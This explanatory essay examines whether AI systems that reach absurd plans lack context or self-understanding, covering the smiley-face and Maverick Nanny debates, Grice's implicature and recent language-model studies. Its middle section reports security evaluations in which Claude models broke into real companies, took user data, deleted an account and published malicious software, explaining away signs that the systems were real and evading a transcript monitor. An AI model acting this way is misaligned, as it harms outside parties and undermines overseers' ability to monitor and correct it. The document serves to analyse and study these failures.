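# Whether capable AI systems understand context and their own reasoning

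## The argument from bizarre conclusions

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss an imagined machine that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and reward. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a version of the example in *Moral Machines*, a 2012 *New Yorker* article, and compared the machine to a genie that grants what people ask for rather than what they want. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the article and calls the machine the Maverick Nanny. Some writers treat such stories as a warning about powerful machines. Others think the stories are self-refuting, because a machine that could make this mistake would not be intelligent and so would not be powerful.

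Both camps agree that the drip fits the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose. The *stated goal* is the goal as a system receives it, whether in words, in code or as a reward. The *intended meaning* is what the people who gave the goal wanted done. A *bizarre conclusion* is a plan or answer that fits the stated goal on some reading but that almost anyone would reject as absurd. The camps disagree about what has gone wrong. The machine may lack *contextual understanding*, which is a grasp of what people meant, what situation it is in and what matters there. It may lack *self-understanding*, which includes both knowing that its reasoning can go wrong (fallibility) and knowing how it reached a conclusion (introspection). Or it may have both kinds of understanding and aim at something other than what its makers wanted.

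### Goals, agents and language models

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes what happens and chooses again. Its *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake; its *instrumental goals* are what it pursues as means. A chess program has winning as its final goal and the capture of a bishop, on some move, as an instrumental one. Theorists often write the final goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states that rank higher. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

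EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*. A maximising agent takes the action with the highest total.

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent following this formula would choose the drip. Let U be average human happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that better medicine, housing and work would bring the average to 7 with a probability of 0.8 and leave it at 5 otherwise, for an expected utility of 6.6. Suppose that the drip would bring the average to 10 with a probability of 0.9 and drop it to 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 9. The agent therefore chooses the drip. It could correctly predict that people would object beforehand, but objections count in this function only so far as they lower happiness. The two camps disagree, in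 part, about whether any capable machine would use so simple a function.

Programmers do not have to write the goal as a formula. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, some process gives the results a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network, which is made of simple computing units whose connection strengths change with training. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to respond well to requests, and users state their goals to it in ordinary language. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. When developers connect such a model to tools, such as a web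 browser, and let it act over many steps, it works as an agent.

### Smiley faces

The dispute began with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, criticised the idea in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) that used the network as its source of reward might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley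 faces. The system would appear to work well during development and fail only after it became smarter than its programmers.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story contradicts itself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn that distinction, and that face-recognition systems were already picking out particular people in surveillance video. In an earlier message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard had argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that beats any human, so a critic should not assume a bad one.

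Yudkowsky (2008) answers in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is much easier than classifying them correctly. A program can tell them apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in a new image marks it as a true smile. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. Any feasible set of examples fits a vast number of those divisions. He imagines a training set with three smiles in the positive class and a few frowns, cats, a boat and a car in the negative. One rule that fits all these labels will later admit molecular smiley faces, and another will exclude them. The machine's way of generalising determines which rule it learns, but that rule is correct only if it fits what people want to use the word "smile" for. Someone sorting paintings, for example,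 would say that the Mona Lisa smiles, even though she is only paint.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then test it on 100 more, and it gets every one right. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network does no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never traced a source for the story and says it may not be true, so it has no weight as evidence.

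Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly talking past each other on the narrow point about faces. Yudkowsky could grant that a superintelligence would be able to tell a smiley from a face. He was worried about the class of things that training had fixed as rewarding while the machine was still weak, which engineers would hard-wire under Hibbard's original plan. Yudkowsky's better reply does not depend on the machine misclassifying anything. He argues that even if the machine's concept of "smile" matched Hibbard's in every case, it would still do best, once it had the power, by wiring human faces into permanent smiles and copying them.

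By 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would shape the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky expected the same outcome, except that the machine would now produce things that resembled, by its own concepts, programmers saying yes. In a later message in the 2006 exchange, Hibbard protested that these were special cases built to fail trivially and demonstrated no general problem. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and rewards, and that promising an unspecified better implementation could not answer it. Both complaints have some force. An example chosen for its absurdity shows that a failure is conceivable but not how likely it is, while an appeal to good engineering relies on engineers knowing which cases to guard against.

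### The singularity paradox and the Maverick Nanny

Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines that design better machines cause an explosion of intelligence, and the paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines for being "too dumb to possess commonsense". His example is an order to make all people happy. Anyone would understand this to mean things like health, wealth and loving relationships, but a machine might kill everyone because that would leave no one unhappy. It might also perform lobotomies, surgically fix smiles on faces, or give people a daily cocktail of cocaine, Ecstasy and other drugs. Yampolskiy writes that the only question for the machine is which method is fastest or cheapest to carry out.

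His list mixes different kinds of failure. Killing everyone exploits a quirk of logic, by which a statement about all people is true when there are none. A machine that chose surgical smiles might be mistaking a sign of happiness for happiness itself. The drug cocktail is absurd because people care about much besides pleasure, but a machine that chose it may understand pleasure correctly and know about those other concerns, yet be indifferent to them. The absurdity of a plan is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of understanding in some of these cases than in others.

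Loosemore pressed Hibbard's charge of contradiction hardest. He quotes a MIRI text by Luke Muehlhauser in which a superintelligence, programmed to maximise human happiness, finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a utopia. In Loosemore's account, this machine is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet believes that benevolence toward humanity might involve doing something to people violently against their will. He remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars, yet the machine's defenders call it superintelligent. He first called this combination a "glaring inconsistency". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay, calls it only a prima facie inconsistency and describes the Nanny as a machine with good intentions and faulty programming. The retreat is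 sensible, because the machine in Muehlhauser's text finds unforeseen implications in its "decision criteria", and a machine can follow its criteria without holding any belief about what benevolence involves.

Yudkowsky had already replied, in 2011, to people who find it self-evident that a superintelligence would not misread its own code. He said they imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent that receives its code as instructions and can reinterpret them where the programmer made a mistake. Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because additional code could compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also considered such a check and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine set to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers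 before acting would rewire them before consulting them. Whether the check prevents the rewiring depends largely on how it works. A condition that every plan must pass would block the rewiring along with the drip, but if the programmers' approval is one more quantity to maximise, the machine has a reason to manufacture that approval.

Loosemore also blames all these stories on one kind of design, a logic-based machine that derives plans from explicit goal statements and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argues that a machine that made decisions by balancing many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human brains do, would take far more context into account. He noted in 2014 that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind. Large language models are neural networks and in that respect are closer to the design he preferred, so their behaviour is relevant to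 his claim in a way that no 2014 system's was.

The psychologist Steven Pinker restated the objection for general readers in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He lists the drips, the jars and the smiley faces, and calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet liable to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He adds that they also require designers gifted enough to build an omnipotent machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

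### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning that these critics share runs as follows.

1. The system draws a bizarre conclusion from its stated goal.
2. Anything that understood the context, or its own fallibility, would not draw that conclusion.
3. So the system lacks one or the other.
4. Whatever lacks them is not intelligent.

If all this holds, the system is not intelligent. The word "or" in premise 2 lets critics argue in different ways. Hibbard and Pinker argue that an intelligent machine would use context to see what people meant. Loosemore adds that it would know its reasoning can fail and would treat its makers' horror as a sign that it had. On a strict reading of premise 2, either kind of understanding would be enough to stop the plan, so a machine that goes ahead must lack both. The critics need only show that it lacks one, provided premise 4 means that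 lacking even one disqualifies a machine from being intelligent.

Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker use the argument to show that a certain machine could not exist. They suppose that a superintelligence decides on the drip, derive from premises 2 to 4 that it is not intelligent, and reject the supposition as contradictory. This works only if premise 2 is true of every machine that anyone could build, which is a strong claim. The argument also overlooks that a machine might not deserve the word "intelligent" and still be able to rewire brains. Yampolskiy agrees that his machine lacks common sense but still reviews ways of protecting humanity from it.

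To close the gap, a critic has to show that a machine without this understanding would also lack power. Loosemore tries to do so in the longer version of his essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that a machine that dismissed all evidence against the drip would probably have reasoned that way throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. This claim about how errors spread is plausible for errors of fact, since a machine that is often wrong about the world will fail at most of what it tries. It is less plausible for an error confined to the final goal, which need not impair the machine's grasp of physics or engineering.

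The same four steps can also be used to argue that an existing system is not intelligent. Premise 1 is then the observation that a real system gave an absurd answer, from which the critic infers that it did not understand. If the tank story were true, most people would readily say this about the network. Pinker called the AI systems of his day idiot savants with a brittle mastery of the problems they were set up to solve, though he was writing before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. Premise 2 is easier to defend in this version because it has to hold only for the system in question. But the system also has recorded successes, and the critic must explain why its failures should count for more.

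### Where the two sides part

Hibbard and Pinker doubt that premise 1 would ever be true of a powerful machine, because competent engineers would train the recogniser properly and test the product. Yudkowsky accepts the outcome but would object to how the premise describes it, because saying that the machine "draws a conclusion from its stated goal" suggests that it tried to work out what its makers wanted and got it wrong. On his account, the machine correctly worked out how to obtain whatever its training had made rewarding.

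The same ambiguity affects premise 2, where most of the disagreement lies. A machine with a good grasp of context would not draw the bizarre conclusion if that conclusion is "this is what my makers meant", but it might understand perfectly what its makers meant and still conclude "this plan scores highest". The *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* sets these two readings against each other. Hibbard argues that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser generally agrees, but replies that the ability to learn values and act on them does not give the machine a motive to do so. Critics who accept that reply can still argue from the machine's fallibility, as Loosemore does. He insists that his objection needs no premise about human values, only that the machine knows its own reasoning can fail.

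Step 3 follows from the first two, and no one disputes it separately. Whether premise 4 holds depends on what intelligence is. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be intelligent, though Goertzel feels the goal is in some sense stupid. Loosemore regards such definitions as sleight of hand because they replace the ordinary notion of intelligence, which people take from human minds, with one that the Maverick Nanny can satisfy. Defenders of these definitions can appeal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

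Pinker's position is harder to classify. In arguing that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", which is close to Bostrom's thesis. In discussing the drip, he counts the ability to read a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence. The two statements are compatible, since reading intentions is a skill that a machine can have whatever its goals are. But if goals are extraneous, a machine could read its makers' intentions correctly and still not have the goal of carrying them out.

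## Understanding a request in its context

Understanding a request in context takes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Suppose that a woman asks a software assistant with access to her diary and email, "Can you move the dentist to Friday?" The assistant has to grasp the *speaker's meaning*, which is that she wants a new appointment, even though her words literally ask what it is able to do. It also has to judge *relevance*, which means picking out the few stored facts that bear on the request. Among thousands of unrelated emails, an old one mentions that she flies to Oslo at noon on Friday. The assistant also needs *situational awareness*, a correct picture of where it is and what its actions affect. The booking page may belong to the clinic, or it may be a practice copy that the assistant's developers built, where cancelling an appointment inconveniences nobody.

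An assistant could interpret her sentence correctly and still book a slot at half past twelve because it never connected the flight with the appointment. Another could remember the flight but book four morning slots to see which went through, because it assumed the page was a practice copy. Both understood what she meant, though someone who saw only the result might conclude that neither did. Premise 2 of the argument from bizarre conclusions can lead to the same mistake, because it treats understanding the context as a single thing. A critic who infers from an absurd plan that the machine lacked this understanding still has to show which part of it was missing.

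### What the speaker meant

Most later work on speaker's meaning builds on that of the British philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Meaning* (1957), he proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to affect her hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that hearers infer the intention from the words by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker tries to give enough information but not too much, to say only what she has grounds to believe, to be relevant and to be clear.

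Grice's example is a driver who has run out of petrol. A passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver can work out that he meant it:

1. He said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that he has stopped cooperating.
3. His remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that the garage was, or at least might be, open and selling petrol.
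4. He knows that the driver can work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it.
5. So he meant the driver to think that the garage may be open.

The passer-by could cancel the implication by adding that the garage closes on Sundays, but he could not cancel the literal content of his remark.

The same reasoning applies to an order to maximise human happiness. Cooperative speakers leave out what their hearers can fill in, and nobody who gives such an order lists everything the machine must not do to people while carrying it out. A hearer who assumes the speaker is cooperative will understand that the unstated limits still apply. Gaps in instructions are therefore a normal part of good communication, and a system that could act only on complete instructions would be useless to most people. Grice's steps end in a belief about what the speaker intended, though, and the hearer may or may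 not act on it.

Chatbots based on large language models handle many indirect requests well. When a user asks whether they can summarise a document, few just answer "yes". Researchers have found that chatbots have more trouble when the user leaves out something they cannot safely guess. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic problems and summaries. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at the start. The models did nearly as well as with the original wording when they received all the pieces in one message, so the splitting itself did little harm. Performance fell because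 the models tended to guess the missing details early, produce a full answer too soon and build on it even after the user had supplied details that contradicted it.

In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested whether models can tell what they need to ask. Each problem lacked one necessary fact, and the model had to choose from a list the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They sometimes failed to find the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Chenyang Yang and colleagues studied requirements that software developers had left out of their instructions to a model. The models met such requirements without being told 41.1% of the time, but instructions with gaps were twice as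 likely as complete ones to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The models mostly understood the sentences they were given but made mistakes about what those sentences left unstated, especially in judging whether they could fill a gap themselves or needed to ask. Grice's maxims are of limited help here, because knowing that a speaker is being relevant does not tell a hearer which unstated facts the request depends on.

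### Which facts matter

AI researchers met this difficulty in the 1960s and called it the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described it in 1969, wanted a machine to reason in formal logic about the effects of its actions. They could easily state that painting a block changes its colour, but they also had to state that painting it leaves its position the same, because the machine could not infer this from logic alone. With 100 possible actions and 500 properties of the world, the machine may need up to 50,000 such statements, almost all of them about properties that an action does not change.

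Philosophers turned this technical problem into a general question about how any thinker finds the relevant facts without first examining all the irrelevant ones. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon, and it explodes. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but had not considered that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room and is still busy ignoring the thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant when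 the bomb goes off.

R1 is relevant to the dispute about the drip because it had the decisive fact but failed to use it. Loosemore makes a similar complaint about the logical machines he thinks the doomsday stories assume. He says such a machine may attach a degree of certainty to a conclusion, but once it has reached one, it "does not then allow context to matter".

Language models avoid the paralysis of Dennett's later robots because they do not derive consequences one by one from a list of facts, and they have learned from text in which people mostly mention what is relevant. But they still make R1's kind of mistake. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a transcript of a 2025 conversation with Mitchell at Princeton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes asking each new chatbot to play rock-paper-scissors and to go first. It writes "rock", he replies "paper", and it congratulates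 him. After winning several rounds, he asks how he managed it, and it says something like he must be good at reading robot minds. Narayanan said that almost no chatbot up to then had understood that taking turns gives the second player the win.

The chatbot knows the rules, judges each round correctly and understands that it has been invited to play. Yet it overlooks the disadvantage of going first, which a child would notice, perhaps because people nearly always describe the game with both players moving at once. The example is an anecdote without counts, and the remark about mind-reading could be banter. The repeated losses are better evidence, since a player who understood the situation would have refused to go first or at least complained.

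Narayanan says these systems make such errors because they cannot see outside the box they are in. Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, discuss another case in which this was literally true. Mitchell had asked ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. The picture contained an elephant, but the chatbot assured her that it did not. The chatbot had passed her request to a separate image generator and had no access to the result. Better understanding could have helped it only to recognize that it could not see the picture. Narayanan noted that newer products, in which the language model makes the image itself, already seemed to have removed the problem. Some apparent failures of understanding therefore result from what a system can access, and engineers can fix them without making the system better at judging relevance.

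### Knowing whether a test is real

Situational awareness matters more when a system can act. The most detailed evidence about it comes from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

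Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises had noticed it. The instructions set no limits on where a model could search. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first review of about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

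The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as a supply-chain problem in AI testing rather than four independent failures by models. One partner built all four tests, and the outlet had earlier reported breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. The shared fault explains how the models reached the internet, but they did different things there, so it cannot explain their behavior.

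In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intended. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had based its claims about what the models believed solely on what they wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had since interrupted copies of the runs with questions, and had restarted the models from chosen points after editing the evidence in front of them. They now saw both *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

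#### Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as an actual one, and in four runs the model found the actual company's website after failing to complete the exercise. It took data about the company's users and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account. Anthropic later asked copies of the model, at various points in the attack, whether the company was real and whether they had authorisation. They said the company was real 89% of the time and that they had authorisation 75% of the time. When asked what kind of system the target was, they gave the highest average probability, 47%, to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers.

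The model had no evidence of any such arrangement. It based its reasoning on the shared name and on being able to reach the site from the exercise. In the reruns, it raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. Opus 4.7 therefore had the knowledge it needed and could apply it when asked the right question. Like R1, it failed to treat that question as relevant on its own.

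The editing experiments support this reading. When the transcript was unaltered, the model went on to interact with the real site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the figure at about 67%, as expected if the model already knew the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and most of that interaction was reading without changing anything. When the operator explicitly prohibited access, the figure fell to zero.

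#### Claude Mythos 5

During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 saw strong signs that it was on the real internet and explained them away. It published harmful software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems ran it, and then got into a security company's database. According to Anthropic, the model had noted early on that publishing the software would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the software, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

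To test whether the model could read the signs correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not discuss whether it was real in the rest. The results from the copies and the run are not quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not seen the assurance that there was no internet access. A model that has received that assurance has some reason to be suspicious of realistic details, since designers of such exercises often add them on purpose.

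A calculation with invented numbers shows how far that suspicion could reasonably go. Suppose that, after the assurance, the model is 99% sure it is in a simulation, so the odds that the internet is real are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each new sign is independent and three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each sign triples the odds, so after five signs they are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. The model could avoid this result by supposing that it is in a perfect replica of the internet, where every sign would appear just as it does in reality. But then no further sign would be evidence either way, and the model would have to find out by some other means or hold back because of what would happen to other people if it were wrong.

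Mythos 5 did neither, and its stated doubts shrank as the signs accumulated. Anthropic stopped copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the software, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% some 180 actions later and near zero when the model published the software. The initial assurance cannot explain this fall, because the model had received it before giving any of these answers. The researchers suspect that the model's own previous steps increasingly influence how it interprets what comes next. In a related test, they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

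Its actions also depended less on its stated beliefs than one would expect if it had simply been mistaken. When the researchers added signs that the situation was real just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on at about the same rate as before, roughly 45%. When they inserted a statement that a particular machine was live and on the public internet, the system never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

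Anthropic also looked for doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into words. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the setting simulated, the translation indicated that the setting was real. The translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive. On balance, Mythos 5 seems to have been able to recognise its situation but to have reasoned in a way that kept it from doing so. It remains unclear whether the model ever sincerely believed the setting was simulated.

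#### The two other models

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did try to find out whether its environment was real. When its assigned target shut down, it ran tests on the internet connection and reasoned about them for roughly 50,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, then broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. Separate copies judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning at the time. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because this model was deliberating about whether its environment was real.

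Eventually this model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and suggested cautiously that more advanced models might respond better. Later experiments suggest that this assessment was generous. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns, but it did so in every rerun when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the setting was real. When they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

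The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered a third party's machine. It never called the setting a simulation. It described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1%. Anthropic has investigated this incident less thoroughly than the others.

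Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company whose models were at fault, and language models did much of the grading. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the use of AI in the company's research and is separate from that investigation.

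In all four cases, the models understood that Anthropic wanted the hidden information but did not infer that it wanted the information only from machines inside the exercise. The assurance that there was no internet access implied that limit. The models could easily have worked it out by Grice's reasoning, since a cooperative tester who says that a setting is closed does not want the model to search for a way out. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

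### Whether testing would weed out such systems

Some critics argue that a system with serious blind spots of this sort would never get far enough to do much damage. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a technology more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less, so a system without common sense would fail long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology rather than a matter of luck.

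The argument is persuasive for errors that are frequent and easy to observe. A shopkeeper would notice a robot stealing paperclips, for example. The argument also fits much of what has happened to over-literal reading, which is less common in chatbots than the old stories about genies would suggest. A developer's tests can also catch a more serious fault before release.

But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of failures that developers did not catch before release. Microsoft's developers evidently did not expect people to have long conversations with the early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, and it behaved erratically in them. Google apparently never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed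 two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records included that information, but with a new patient it would come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in risky fields will and should be slow. Their examples also show that a system can pass its tests because the tests leave out the real conditions that would expose its flaws.

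Anthropic's incidents fit that description closely. Anthropic says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic halted its security tests on the day in July when it found the first suspicious transcripts, but the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed that month dated from April, and it did not find another, from January, until August. By the end of July it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The filtering argument assumes that people can first try a system where mistakes are harmless, but this test environment turned out to be connected to the real world, and the test itself caused the damage.

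Defenders of the argument can reply that none of these models was in ordinary use. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards its released models have, as is standard in security tests, and it found that the filters it now uses on released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

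Newer models also show signs of improvement. When Anthropic reproduced the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is roughly the cycle of failure and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though the failures had already harmed outsiders. The improvement is also hard to verify. The newer models did harm only when they had concluded, correctly in these reproductions, that the setting was fake, and a simulation cannot easily establish what a model would do if it discovered that its setting was real.

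Loosemore's argument is bolder than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which requires only that people would withhold power from a flawed system. He predicts that a mind's errors are connected, so the Maverick Nanny's errors would have shown up throughout its development and kept it from ever becoming superintelligent.

Training records now allow a partial check. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes for cases in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way round it and then acted against it. It found mild cases in 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. So Loosemore was right to expect earlier instances of the same fault, but Mythos 5 still became one of the most capable models of its generation,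 and Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild cases are related to the severe one. A system can still learn other things well when the habit appears in only a few episodes out of a hundred, often when a task is badly designed or impossible.

The Maverick Nanny hears its makers object and goes ahead anyway. Mythos 5 differs on this point, which is the one that matters most to Loosemore. It abandoned its original route whenever it was told plainly that its target was real, and it usually stopped when someone had just reminded it of its limits. Mythos 5 sometimes missed context, but other people's words could correct it. This makes its failure less alarming than the Nanny's but harder to detect by testing, because a tester's question can prompt the correct answer.

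## Knowing what was meant and acting on it

In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Loosemore in an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that a superintelligence may understand a wish and not care what the person meant by it. The essay opens with a parody of reasoning that overlooks this possibility. Someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. The parodied argument is that this could not happen, because a superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and would not act from hatred unless somebody deliberately built it to hate. Anyone who wants a safe machine would therefore need only tell it to be friendly.

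### Bensinger's argument

Set out in steps, the argument behind the title runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they do.
2. What it does depends on its goal as well as its understanding. It can have an accurate model of its makers' wishes and a goal that does not refer to them.
3. Its makers have to give it a goal at the start, when it is what Bensinger calls a seed, too simple to understand them. Their own understanding of what they value is also incomplete.
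4. As the seed improves itself, it uses the goal it already has to choose between possible changes, so it has no reason to replace that goal with a better one.
5. The finished machine may therefore see exactly where its makers went wrong and carry on regardless.

An obvious remedy is to instruct the seed to replace its first goal with its makers' real one as soon as it is clever enough to understand what that is. Bensinger answers that the programmers have to write this instruction in a form the seed can use before it knows what "our real goal" refers to. They would have to supply signs for recognising the right goal, and an error in those signs would lead the seed to a different one. They cannot ask the finished machine for help with the code, because it will not exist until they have written it.

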